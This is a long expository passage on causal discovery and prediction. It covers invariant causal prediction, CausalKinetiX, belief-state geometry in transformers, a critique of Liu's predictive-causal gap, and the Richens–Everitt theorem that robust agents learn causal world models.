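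Researchers with one long record can divide it into settings themselves, as long as they don't use the outcome to do so. They can sort the river data by season, because the river doesn't affect the season. If they sorted it into days of high and low water, the guarantee would no longer hold, because selecting days by the river level changes the relation between the level and its causes.

The 2015 paper also applies the idea to experiments in which biologists disabled individual genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied clearly more in the experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty subset was not stable. Adjusting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, left no significant difference. YPL273W is therefore a candidate cause, but it would remain one only if every stable subset included it.

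The search soon requires a lot of computation, because each extra variable doubles the number of subsets, and twenty variables have more than a million. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) describes a remaining gap between methods that run quickly and methods that make good use of limited data under mild assumptions. It proposes using invariance as a soft penalty that steers a predictor towards stable relations. This improves predictions, but recovering the exact causal equation is no longer the goal.

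### CausalKinetiX

Invariant causal prediction assumes that no causal loop passes through the target, so predators and prey, which affect each other's numbers, don't fit its assumptions. The causes it reports may also predict the target poorly, because it keeps only variables that appear in every stable subset. In *Learning stable and predictive structures in kinetic systems*, Pfister, Bauer and Peters (2019) developed CausalKinetiX to deal with both problems. It looks for a formula that gives the target's rate of change from the current values of other variables. This approach allows loops and doesn't require a model of how the other variables evolve.

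The researcher begins with a list of candidate formulas. For chemical reactions these might be weighted sums of concentrations and of products of two concentrations. If there are too many possible terms, a preliminary screening keeps those that are most useful for prediction. The data come from several experiments, each of which the researchers may have repeated. For every candidate formula and every repetition, the method then takes four steps:

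1. **Smooth the data.** It draws a smooth curve through the noisy measurements of the target without using the candidate formula. The mean squared distance between this curve and the measurements, RSS_A, is the baseline error.
2. **Fit the formula elsewhere.** It estimates the formula's coefficients from all the *other* experiments. Then it inserts the measurements from the current experiment into the formula to obtain a predicted rate of change at each time point.
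3. **Smooth the data again with fixed slopes.** It draws a second curve through the same measurements of the target, but now the slope at each time point must equal the predicted rate of change. The error of this curve is RSS_B.
4. **Compare the two curves.** It computes (RSS_B − RSS_A)/RSS_A, the relative increase in error that the fixed slopes cause.

The formula's non-invariance score is the average of this last quantity over all repetitions. For instance, if the baseline error is 0.02 and the fixed slopes raise it to 0.03, that repetition contributes 0.5. A correct formula yields nearly correct slopes, so its score is close to zero. The rival formula for the predators, with coefficients from the original setting, would give a slope of 0.125 at a point where the data rise at 0.05, so the second curve would miss the measurements. The method detects this mismatch only because it estimates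 the coefficients without the current experiment. A formula that fits badly everywhere also gets a high score, so a low score requires both accuracy and stability.

To rank the variables, the researcher also uses the scores, taking the K formulas with the lowest ones and calculating the share that contain each variable. A true cause should be in all of them, but an irrelevant variable will be in some too, because adding it with a coefficient near zero does not make a good formula's score worse. Pfister and colleagues prove that, with enough repetitions and closely spaced measurements, every stable formula gets a lower score than every unstable one. The proof requires consistent estimates of the curves and coefficients. If the experiments also differ enough to leave only one underlying stable rule, the expected share for each true cause approaches 1, while for any other variable it ends up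 no higher than (K − 1)/K. With K at 20, the shares could be as close as 1 and 0.95, a difference that may be undetectable in real data.

Pfister and colleagues first tried the method on simulations with known causes. They used a published model of 11 substances involved in the reactions between sugars and a milk protein during heating. Each of the 500 simulations had one undisturbed experiment and four in which they changed the starting amounts or blocked reactions at random. They left alone the reactions in the target's own equation, so the simulations satisfied the method's main assumption by design. In more than half of the simulations, the method ranked every true cause above every other variable, and it did better than the methods that relied on prediction alone.

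### The metabolic study

The harder trial used measurements from living cells. The data covered a target substance and 411 metabolites (small molecules that cells make and use) at 11 time points, under five experimental conditions with three replicates each. Some conditions raised the amount of the target and others lowered it. Screening left 100 possible terms, and CausalKinetiX searched all three-term formulas built from them. Pfister and colleagues compared the result with formulas from a method that minimises prediction error over the pooled data.

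When all five conditions were used for fitting, the ten-term predictive formula was more accurate than CausalKinetiX, with an average error of 0.83 against 0.96. When each condition was left out in turn and predicted using coefficients estimated from the other four, the average error was 1.41 for CausalKinetiX and 2.95 for the ten-term formula. A three-term predictive formula did even worse, at 3.45, so the number of terms alone doesn't explain the difference.

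In this comparison, the researchers chose each formula using data from all five conditions, including the one to be predicted, and left that condition out only when estimating the coefficients. In a stricter version, they repeated the whole search without the condition to be predicted. They call this a very hard problem and report that CausalKinetiX still generalised best. Metabolite 33 ranked first in all five searches and metabolite 168 was always in the top six, but several other rankings changed depending on which condition was left out.

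The predictive method also estimates its coefficients differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stability. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer. The researchers added five terms to the three-term formula, choosing them with either the usual score, which leaves out the current experiment, or a version that includes it. The formula chosen with the second version fit familiar conditions better but predicted new ones less accurately.

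These results support the conclusion that selecting formulas for stability improved predictions under new conditions. They cannot show that CausalKinetiX found the causes, because nobody knows which metabolites control the target. Pfister and colleagues recommend using the ranking as a list of candidates for further experiments.

### When a stable relation is not causal

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, assumes unlimited data and settings that differ enough but never alter the target's own mechanism. Under these conditions, the stable subsets of variables are exactly those that include all the target's direct causes and none of its effects, direct or indirect. They can also include irrelevant variables. For example, rainfall together with last year's price of bread predicts the river as stably as rainfall alone. A stable subset may therefore contain more than the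 direct causes, but the direct causes alone form the smallest one.

The condition that settings "differ enough" combines two requirements, and an experiment can meet one without the other. First, some setting must change how the target's effects arise, or the test won't expose them as effects. The two seasons didn't do this for the well. If its owner starts pumping at irregular times, so that the variance of the well's noise rises from 1 to 4, the best weights on rainfall and the well change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, and the pair is no longer stable. Second, some setting must change any missing cause in a way that reaches the target, or the test won't show that the set of causes is incomplete. A missing cause can vary without affecting the target. A burst pipe has no effect on a field that rain has already flooded, so data from rainy weeks would not reveal that burst pipes flood fields.

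Pumping also changes which predictor is more accurate. Before it starts, the formula that uses rainfall and the well has an error variance of 0.5, compared with 1 for the causal predictor, which uses rainfall alone. Once pumping starts, the first formula, with its old weights of 0.5 and 0.5, has an error variance of 1.25, while the causal predictor's is still 1.

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, found the same pattern in a real device. They built a computer-controlled tunnel with a light source, polarising filters and sensors, and predicted the reading of one sensor by linear regression. The formula that used only the direct causes, the red, green and blue settings of the source, was the most stable when they changed the source, a filter or the parameters of other sensors. Formulas with additional variables had lower errors on the training data but higher errors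 when an intervention affected those variables. Using a separate wind tunnel, they also trained a small neural network to infer the position of a hatch from a curve of air pressure. A slight change in how the barometer averaged its measurements made the network fail.

A large comparison on social data seems to be evidence against the view that causal models generalise better. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) examined 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In every task, a model that used all available features was more accurate than a model restricted to features with a causal influence on the outcome, in both familiar and new settings. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new setting. Nastl and Hardt conclude that people who want to generalise "might as well train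 the best possible model on all available features".

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the causal features in these tasks did not behave like a complete set of causes. In three of the datasets with the largest gaps in accuracy, many features labelled causal, such as place of birth in the income task, had relations to the outcome that changed greatly between domains. The labels may have been wrong, or unmeasured causes may also have influenced the outcome. Many of the other features kept nearly the same relation to the outcome, so a model could safely use them. The reply also includes a simulation in which using all features gives better predictions than using only the causal ones, until the non-causal features reverse their relation to the outcome. This is a weak illustration because the simulation generates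 the outcome directly from the features it calls non-causal. Read as a causal model, it makes those features causes, and the reversal changes the equation for the outcome itself.

Nastl and Hardt's results are what we would expect from the river example when no domain disturbs the effects of the target. They are good evidence against using causal features as a general recipe for accuracy, and they show that a model can perform well in several new settings without being causal. They don't undermine invariance as a test, because that test compares relations across settings and would have rejected many of the features labelled causal.

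Hidden causes are a more serious problem. In one simulation, Pfister and colleagues produced the target from two substances, H₂ and X₃. Another substance, X₂, came from the same source as H₂ and disappeared at a similar rate, so the amounts of the two rose and fell almost together. When H₂ was missing from the data, the methods, including CausalKinetiX, selected X₂ as a cause. None of the 16 experimental conditions changed the relationship between X₂ and H₂ by much. When Pfister and colleagues varied X₂'s rate of disappearance more widely, X₂ still helped prediction but no longer gave a stable formula. CausalKinetiX then usually ranked the true cause X₃ above every other variable. More settings therefore protect against this error only if some of them make the hidden cause and its substitute vary differently.

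Other methods allow hidden common causes but make different assumptions. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes one called backShift, which assumes that the system is linear and that each setting only adds shifts to the variables. Hidden common causes then contribute the same amount to the covariances in every setting, so subtracting one setting's covariances from another's removes that contribution. The remaining differences can identify the coefficients if the shifts vary enough. The 2015 paper on invariant causal prediction also includes a version for hidden variables, which requires that the settings don't affect them. In the river example, a hidden influence on both rainfall and the river would have to behave the same way in both seasons.

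Even when all the assumptions hold, the statistical test may not work as intended. Patel checked three stability tests that do not assume linear relations. Each should wrongly reject a stable subset 5 percent of the time, but one did so 49 percent of the time and another did so every time. The third was better but still rejected too often. The guarantee of invariant causal prediction depends on the true causes passing the test, so with a rejection rate of 49 percent, the method would guarantee a list free of false causes only about half the time.

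The requirement that no setting alter the target's own equation is strict for physical systems, where friction or a motor may act directly on the quantity of interest. Gui, Li and Ji (2025), in *Discovering Physics Laws of Dynamical Systems via Invariant Function Learning*, relax it by looking for the part of the equation that all settings share. In their example, one pendulum swings freely, another has friction, and a third has a motor, so the equation takes a different form each time. They train a neural network to split each equation into a common function and a part specific to the setting, and require the common function to carry no information about which setting the data came from. They aim to recover the term for gravity, α² sin θ, where θ is the pendulum's angle. The method can only separate what varies between settings, so if every pendulum in the data had the same friction, friction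 would count as part of the common law.

### A test for a neural forecaster

A neural forecaster usually has no short list of coefficients to compare across settings, but researchers can apply the same test to its forecasts. They choose a target variable and a change to the system that doesn't alter the rule that determines the target. They train the network without data from the changed system, keep its parameters fixed, and measure how well it forecasts the target there. Holding back random days from every setting isn't enough, because that tests only the prediction claim.

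For the predators and prey, the network could train on many populations with k₁ at 0.1 and face a population with k₁ at 0.05. Suppose that it receives two successive snapshots, as GraphCast does. The difference between them gives an estimate of dA/dt, so the network has the information it needs for either the predator equation or the rival formula. At the state used above, with a forecast one time unit ahead, the two possibilities lead to different patterns of error:

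- If the network has learned the predator equation, its forecast for the predators is off by only about 0.004, while its forecast for the prey is off by about 0.07. The prey forecast *should* fail, because the prey's own rule has changed and the network has no input for k₁.
- If the network has learned the rival formula, the forecast for the predators is off by roughly as much as the forecast for the prey.

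An average error over both populations would hide this difference, so researchers need to score each variable separately. They also need to supply the true current state before each forecast, because in a long rollout the error in the prey would soon spread to the predators even if the network had the right rule for them. The change in the prey also begins to affect the predators before a single time step is over, which causes the small error of 0.004. The time step has to be short because longer steps make the two patterns harder to tell apart.

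A network can also fail because the changed system reaches states that were absent from the training data. Patel notes that a comparison between settings is meaningful only where their data overlap. Researchers can start the changed population from states in the training data and compare the network's errors there with those in the original setting. The recent history will still be unfamiliar, since prey in the training data never declined at that rate from that state. But the predator equation uses only the current populations, so the unfamiliar history will not cause errors in a network that has learned that equation.

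Training on more varied data doesn't necessarily make a network learn the mechanism. If the training populations differ in their hunting rate k₂ but share the same k₁, the rival formula forecasts the predators well in all of them, while the predator equation with a fixed k₂ does not. Training the network to predict accurately would then push it towards the rival formula, or towards some equivalent way of inferring the hunting rate from the decline of the prey. Such a network could accurately forecast new populations with unfamiliar hunting rates and still fail if k₁ changed.

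Passing the test therefore supports the intervention claim only for the kinds of change the researchers tried. To make a broader claim about a target variable, they would need settings that disturb each of its suspected causes and others that disturb its effects, as pumping disturbs the well. In a simulator, they can make these changes directly. With records of a natural system, they have to rely on differences between seasons or places, or on past disturbances, and they need outside knowledge to argue that none of these changed the rule that determines the target.

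## What a prediction loss rewards in a representation

Researchers can also ask what a network should learn to encode when it is trained to predict. This question has an exact answer for an ideal forecaster with unlimited data and computing power.

### The least a perfect forecaster must remember

The answer comes from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction from about 1989. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) prove its central results in *Computational Mechanics*. They sort all possible pasts of a process into groups, putting two pasts together if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future. They call these groups "causal states", although "predictive states" would be more accurate.

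*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stream of binary digits that cycles through 0, 1 and a random digit. A reader who starts in the middle and sees 01 knows that the random digit comes next. A reader who sees 10 can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the 01 case and has a 25 percent chance of being 0 in the 10 case. The two pasts therefore belong to different predictive states, even though they give the same forecast for the next digit.

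Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that knowing the predictive state is as useful for forecasting as knowing the entire past. They also prove that any other summary that predicts equally well must separate all the pasts that the predictive states separate, except those with no chance of occurring, though it may draw further distinctions. The predictive states are therefore the smallest summary that predicts as well as the entire past, and the only one of that size.

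None of this concerns interventions. Shalizi and Crutchfield write that causality enters their theory only in an "extremely weak sense", which they attribute to David Hume, that one kind of event regularly follows another. The predictive states depend only on the probabilities of the observations, so observationally equivalent models always have the same states. Models A and B therefore share their predictive states, even though they predict different results when someone sets X. *Causal blankets* (2020) says that the states guarantee correct answers about interventions only if the system is fully observed, and that otherwise they are causal in Granger's sense. *Software in the natural world* (2024) repeats the warning.

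Even so, the predictive grouping is usually a good starting point for a causal one. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) groups images in two ways, by the probability of some behaviour when the image occurs naturally and by its probability when an experimenter produces the image. It proves that merging some of the predictive groups almost always gives the causal ones. In the barometer example, low and high readings belong to different predictive groups, but pinning the needle at either has the same effect on storms, so the causal grouping merges them. A perfect predictor thus normally keeps the distinctions that matter for an intervention, but the observations don't show which of the others to drop. The rare exceptions include the treatment that looked unrelated to recovery in the record but would have helped a quarter of all patients.

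### Predictive states inside trained transformers

A training loss doesn't reward a summary for being small or easy to read, so the theory doesn't guarantee that a real network encodes predictive states in a recognisable form. Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether networks do this by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models. In these models, an unobserved variable moves at random among a few values and emits a symbol at each move. A perfect forecaster tracks the probability of each hidden value given the symbols so far. This list of probabilities, known as a belief state, contains all the information in past symbols that helps predict future ones.

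With three hidden values, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and in one of the processes the reachable points form a fractal. A linear probe on the network's 64 final activations recovered the fractal. The fractal became sharper during training, and a probe fitted on 20 percent of the inputs also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the probe placed all the points near the centre of the triangle.

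In another process, as in the 01 and 10 example, different beliefs often lead to the same forecast for the next symbol, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between beliefs in the network closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95) and matched distances between next-symbol forecasts much less closely (R² of 0.31). No single layer contained the full pattern, so the probe needed the activations of all layers together. These processes had at most five hidden values and three symbols. Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network *uses* the beliefs to make its forecasts.

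*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) shows why that test matters. Abdullah X trained transformers on processes with four hidden values and six symbols. When the symbols gave clear evidence of the hidden value, a probe recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.925. But a probe on an untrained transformer did about as well, and so did one that received only the last four symbols. The probe's success therefore reflected information that was already easy to extract from the input. The fractal is better evidence of learning because it emerged during training.

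Activation edits were more informative. X replaced the activations at one position with the average activations for a chosen hidden value. The divergence between the network's forecast distribution and the correct one for that value fell from 0.785 to 0.323. Inserting the average for a wrong value raised it to 0.938. The network's output therefore depended on its activations in the expected way. The effect almost vanished when the symbols carried little information about the hidden value.

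*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) replaced artificial symbols with text closer to English. While the language model Gemma 2 wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on the text alone.

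A probe on the smaller network recovered an ideal observer's beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49, but a control network trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven reached 0.41. A comparison of ring orders gives stronger evidence. Jerpelea averaged the network's activations for each direction, using only text from before the first switch so that traces of a neighbouring direction couldn't affect the result. Of the 2,520 possible ring orders, the true one fitted these averages best, while in the controls it did no better than a typical order. The network had learned something about which directions follow which, although the ring accounted for only 38 percent of the variation among the averages.

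The loss often does not determine how a network arranges what it encodes. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes into a single stream with 432 symbols. A network could forecast this stream equally well by tracking one joint belief, which varies in 242 dimensions, or five separate beliefs, which need only 10 in total. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the trained network's activations, so it had evidently represented the processes separately.

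The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones. This made the five beliefs depend on one another, so tracking them separately became less accurate. The networks still began with about ten dimensions, and with heavier noise they expanded later in training. A network can therefore learn a simpler representation of its data than the one that minimises the loss, at least for a while.

Large language models are harder to study because nobody knows their true hidden variables. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches such models for the same geometric patterns but notes that, without true labels, the belief-state interpretation can't yet be confirmed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a training objective, predicting the network's own next internal state, to encourage belief states rather than relying on the usual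 loss to produce them.

### How far ahead the network must predict

In the 01 and 10 example, a network that predicts one digit at a time benefits from distinguishing the pasts because the difference affects a later forecast. This benefit is greatest when the network carries a memory from step to step. A weather network that starts every forecast from two fresh snapshots has no such memory, so training it on one-step forecasts does not reward encoding anything that matters only later. The representations that the loss rewards may therefore depend on how far ahead the network is trained to forecast.

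*Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) studies this effect in a simple world, a corridor of S positions. The network receives its current position s and a move a, and must predict the position s + a. Moves range from −A to A, and Ratzon and Barak call A the prediction horizon. This differs from how much of the past a network receives, which matters in experiments on orbits. Each position and move has its own arbitrary label, so the input doesn't indicate that position 7 is next to position 8.

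Ratzon and Barak trained deep linear networks to predict the position reached in a corridor after a move of up to A positions in either direction, where A is the horizon. A network can solve this task perfectly by memorising every valid combination of starting position and move. With 30 positions, there are 88 combinations if A is 1 and 690 if A is 15, all of which follow from the single rule of adding the move to the starting position. The activations in the last hidden layer had no clear order when the horizon was short, but they lined up in the order of the positions when it was half the length of the corridor. The horizon needed for this grew in proportion to the corridor's length.

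Part of their explanation concerns depth. A network of L linear layers is equivalent to a single matrix, whose singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of several independent directions. Earlier theorems imply that training such a network favours solutions in which the singular values, each raised to the power 2/L, have a small sum. Two singular values of 1 give a sum of 2 at any depth, while one singular value of 2 gives 4 in a one-layer network but only 1.15 in a ten-layer network. Training therefore tends to produce deep networks that act mainly along a few directions.

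The horizon determines how much a few directions can achieve. When A is small, each position leads only to its nearest neighbours, and a linear predictor needs many separate directions to describe these local links. When A is large, neighbouring positions lead to mostly the same places, and smooth patterns along the corridor explain most of the links. For a circular corridor, Ratzon and Barak's simplest estimate of the effective number of directions is

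S³ / [m(S² + mS − m²)], where m = 2A + 1.

With 100 positions, this gives about 32 directions when A is 1 and 1.6 when A is 25. In the straight corridor, the strongest direction converts the position and move labels to numbers and adds them.

Networks with nonlinear steps behaved similarly. In one test, the observations changed smoothly within each of four rooms but jumped between rooms. Training on short moves produced a representation that reflected only local similarity, while training on longer moves produced one that joined the rooms into a continuous line. Both conditions had the same number of examples, so extra data can't explain the difference. In another test, networks received an image of a handwritten digit and a number to add, and had to draw the sum. Those trained with a wider range of additions did better on combinations they hadn't seen in training. Deeper networks and longer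 horizons also improved performance on unseen routes through a branching tree.

The theory covers fewer cases than these experiments, because Ratzon and Barak derived the formula for the circular corridor but couldn't prove the corresponding result for the straight one. They also found that the benefit can reverse. In one type of network, the representation was simplest when A was about half the corridor's length and became more complex as A increased further. In the digit experiment, they discarded networks that drew poor digits, so the results describe only successful training runs.

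The most important feature of the corridor for causal claims is that the network is told every move. Each allowed move occurs from each position and nothing is hidden, so Kori and Russo's conditions hold and an accurate prediction is also a correct prediction of an intervention's effect. A longer horizon adds an orderly encoding of position and better predictions for unseen combinations, but it can't make up for interventions missing from the data. The records used to train weather models contain no equivalent of the moves.

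### Liu's predictive-causal gap

Liu argues that prediction pressure can lead a network away from causes altogether. The argument divides a system into the part that a modeller wants to understand, called the "system" s, and everything else, called the "environment" e. The worked example has one variable of each kind:

- s(t+1) := 0.05s(t) − 0.90e(t) + noise of variance 0.05
- e(t+1) := 0.98e(t) + noise of variance 0.10

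An encoder compresses the two variables into one number, y = s cos θ + e sin θ. At an angle of 0° it keeps only the system, and at 90° only the environment. A predictor then multiplies y(t) by the best constant to forecast y(t+1). If V is the variance of y and C is the covariance between its successive values, the expected squared error, which Liu calls the risk, is

R = V − C²/V.

The system-only encoder has a risk of 0.174 and the environment-only encoder 0.100. The lowest risk, 0.074, is at 43.7°. Liu concludes that minimizing a predictive loss doesn't select the "causal" encoder, which keeps only s, and that a more powerful network can't fix this because a different encoder has a lower loss.

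The trouble with this conclusion begins with the loss. Because C/V is the one-step autocorrelation ρ, the correlation between successive values of y, the formula is the same as R = V(1 − ρ²). The risk can therefore be low because y is predictable or because y barely varies. Recomputing the example separates the two:

| Encoder | Variance of y | One-step autocorrelation | Share of variance left unpredicted | Risk |
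|---|---|---|---|---|
| System only | 2.31 | 0.962 | 7.5% | 0.174 |
| Environment only | 2.53 | 0.980 | 4.0% | 0.100 |
| Liu's optimum (43.7°) | 0.074 | 0.044 | 99.8% | 0.074 |
| Normalised difference of s and e | 4.75 | 0.985 | 2.9% | 0.139 |

At Liu's optimum, the variance of y is almost equal to the risk, so the predictor explains almost none of that variance. The system and the environment have a correlation of −0.97, so adding them in nearly equal amounts cancels most of their movement and leaves mostly noise. The loss has selected a quantity that varies little and is almost impossible to predict. The normalised difference, in which each variable is divided by its standard deviation and one is subtracted from the other, is far more predictable but has nearly twice the risk. Liu's supplement notes that 43.7° is also the direction of smallest variance, but treats this as a reason why penalising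 variance can't help.

The optimum's weights are 0.72 on s and 0.69 on the environment, e, but by Liu's main theorem, which this example is supposed to prove, the environment's weight should be larger.

A weaker version of the claim holds. If encoders are compared by the share of variance they leave unpredicted, a predictive objective restricted to one number favours a mixture that leans towards the environment. The best encoder gives the environment nearly twice the weight of the system. It has an autocorrelation of 0.987 and leaves 2.6 percent of its variance unpredicted, compared with 7.5 percent for the system-only encoder, which is a modest advantage in this example.

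The environment is a direct cause of the system, so that preference isn't a causal mistake. Its coefficient in the equation for s is −0.90, whereas the coefficient of the system's own past is only 0.05. Successive values of s are highly correlated mainly because the slowly changing environment keeps driving them. The system-only encoder, which Liu calls causal, therefore mispredicts even a simple intervention that sets the value of s. If an experimenter sets s to 3 while e is 0, the next value of s has a mean of 0.15, but the encoder forecasts 2.9.

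Liu also reports that when the loss covers only the next value of s, the best encoder is again almost purely environmental, with an error of about 0.050 against 0.174 for the system-only encoder. The noise in the equation for s has a variance of 0.050, so this encoder captures practically everything that can be known about the system's next value, though Liu treats the result as a severe form of the failure. Liu uses "causal fidelity" to measure how much an encoder responds to s relative to e. This shows how closely the encoder follows the modeller's boundary between system and environment, and a high score can mean that the encoder has left out the main cause.

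### The neural evidence for the gap

In the largest experiment, Liu trained small neural encoders on 539 versions of the linear system, five times each, for 2,695 runs. The mean causal fidelity was 0.49, and only 2.5 percent of the runs exceeded 0.70. The networks' risk was on average 99.3 percent lower than the best linear encoder's. Liu takes this as evidence that the networks had found much more predictable representations.

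The neural encoders could have achieved that improvement more simply, by shrinking their output. The linear encoders had weights of a fixed overall size, but Liu states no such limit for the neural encoders, nor any minimum for the variance of their output. Dividing an encoder's output by 12 divides its risk by 144, a reduction of 99.3 percent, without making anything more predictable. An encoder with a constant output would have a risk of zero. Liu kept the version of each network with the lowest validation error, which would also have favoured shrinking. When the output is nearly constant, causal fidelity compares two tiny sensitivities, so a value near 0.5 is weak evidence of what the network represents. The experiment would need to fix the variance of the output, or score the share of variance predicted, to exclude this collapse.

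Liu also studied linear encoders with 10, 50 and 100 environment variables. Their advantage over the system-only encoder grew from 86 to 92 percent, and they put almost no weight on the system. The reported figures imply that the lowest risk stayed at about 0.10, the noise variance of a single environment variable. The gap grew because the system-only encoder got worse as the number of outside influences increased. In all these experiments, the encoder had to compress everything into one number. Liu's argument that extra capacity doesn't help applies to encoders that compute more complicated functions, but not to encoders that output more numbers. An encoder that outputs two numbers could keep both s and e, which together are the state in the worked example.

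The last experiment used a Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system whose restoring force grows faster than the displacement, driven by a slowly varying environment. Liu trained recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step, to predict either both the oscillator and the environment or only the oscillator. A network counted as environment-dominant if one of its units correlated more strongly with the environment than any unit did with the oscillator. This was true of 55 percent of the networks that predicted both variables and 24 percent of those that predicted only the oscillator.

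Most of these cases were close to ties. Liu reports that the ratio of the two correlations was mostly between 0.99 and 1.05. If a network's ratio had to exceed 1.05 for it to count as environment-dominant, only 1 of the 51 networks in the first group would qualify, and none of the 49 in the second.

Liu considers a change in the environment the more robust test. When the environment's damping tripled and its random disturbances doubled in size, the median error grew by a factor of 1.82 for networks that predicted both variables and did not change (a factor of 1.00) for those that predicted only the oscillator. But the first group's error includes the error in predicting the environment, which had become noisier. The oscillator's noise variance stays at 0.09, while the environment's rises from 0.04 to 0.16. Even with perfect prediction of both variables, the error would grow by a factor of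 (0.09 + 0.16)/(0.09 + 0.04), or 1.92, while the error for the oscillator alone would not change. The observed difference is therefore about what we would expect if both groups predicted perfectly. A fair comparison would score both groups on the oscillator alone.

The part of Liu's argument that holds up concerns limited capacity. When a network can't encode everything, training favors encoding whatever lowers the total loss most, which depends on which outputs the designer chose and how they are weighted. If a quantity contributes little to the loss, a network can forecast accurately overall and still encode that quantity poorly. Anyone using a weather model to study such a quantity would have to check the model's forecasts and its encoding of that quantity separately.

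## When success under change requires a causal model

A forecaster scored only on undisturbed data can reach the lowest possible error and still be wrong about the causes, as the best forecaster for Models A and B shows. Scoring it on interventions as well can reveal the mistake. Success across many interventions should therefore be evidence of causal knowledge, and Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem to that effect in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

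### The robust-agents theorem

The theorem is about agents, meaning anything that makes a decision and receives a score, its utility, which depends on the decision and on the world. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into decisions. Its regret is how much lower its policy's expected utility is than that of the best possible policy. A forecasting model counts as an agent, with the forecast as its decision and the negative of the forecast error as its utility.

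Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns an agent that is told how someone has intervened on the world. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment, and who has to judge their risks without trial and error. Each intervention in the theorem applies a fixed rule to the value a variable would otherwise have had, for instance by setting it to zero or adding two degrees. The theorem also requires random mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened.

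If an agent has zero regret under every such mixture, its decisions determine which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, among the variables that influence its utility. If its regret is at most a small amount δ, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. The errors in this model grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out low-regret policies for these interventions.

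### Recovering a probability from guesses

A small example shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. The probabilities come from Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, but the sprinkler story is an addition. A field is dry on 70 percent of days when its sprinkler is off and 10 percent of days when the sprinkler is on. Each day an agent guesses "dry" or "wet" and scores 1 if it is right. A researcher wants to work out the 70 percent figure from the guesses alone.

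Someone keeps the sprinkler off with probability q and otherwise soaks the field with a hose. The guess "dry" is right with probability 0.7q, and "wet" with probability 1 − 0.7q. These probabilities are equal when q is 5/7, or about 0.71. An agent with zero regret guesses "wet" below that point and "dry" above it. The researcher varies q, notes where the guess switches, and calculates 1/(2 × 5/7) = 0.7.

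To find the other probability, someone keeps the sprinkler *on* with probability q and otherwise dries the field. The guess now switches from "dry" to "wet" at q = 5/9, which means the field is wet on 90 percent of days with the sprinkler on. Forcing the sprinkler on or off changes the probability of a dry field, so the sprinkler is a cause.

A lamp that lights up in response to moisture could produce the same record as the sprinkler. The lamp would be on half the time, and the field would be dry on 70 percent of days with the lamp off and 10 percent of days with it on, or 40 percent overall. Forcing the lamp on or off does nothing to the field, so "wet" is the better guess either way. An agent that treated the lamp as a sprinkler would guess "dry" whenever someone forced it off, and would be right 40 percent of the time instead of 60, a regret of 0.2. An agent can't tell the lamp from the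 sprinkler using the record alone, but it has to treat them differently to keep its regret below 0.2 in both cases.

A researcher can still learn a good deal from an imperfect agent. If the agent's regret in the sprinkler example is at most 0.05, it can make the worse guess only when the two guesses are almost equally good, with q between 0.68 and 0.75. The researcher's estimate then lies between 0.67 and 0.74. If the regret can be as high as 0.1, the range is roughly twice as wide, from 0.64 to 0.78.

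In a longer causal chain, the researcher works backwards from the utility. Once they know how the sprinkler affects the field, they can intervene on the timer that controls the sprinkler and infer the timer's effect from the guesses about the field. This fails only in finely tuned cases, such as when one variable changes the spread of another but only the second variable's average matters to the agent. Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated problems with two hidden variables and measured how errors in the recovered causal graph and probabilities depended on the agent's regret.

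### What the theorem assumes

Some of the conditions are mild. The best decision must depend on the circumstances, because otherwise the agent could ignore them. The researcher must know the utility function and have a list of variables that includes every common cause, although the agent need not observe them all. The agent's decision also must not affect the variables that determine its utility, which is normally true of forecasts but not of most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this last condition and extends the result to agents that act repeatedly with only partial information.

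The demanding condition is low regret under interventions on *every* variable that influences the utility. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer interventions would have learned some but not all causal relations, though they don't prove this.

Another objection, from the Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, is that telling the agent about the intervention directly is unnatural, because real agents have to detect changes with their senses. Richens and Everitt reply that being told makes the task easier, so any knowledge the easier task requires is also necessary for the harder one. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle when the agent acquires the knowledge. An agent may take readings in the changed system before it decides, and may identify the causal structure from those readings. If a network succeeds only after such readings,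 its success doesn't show that the original training data taught it the causes.

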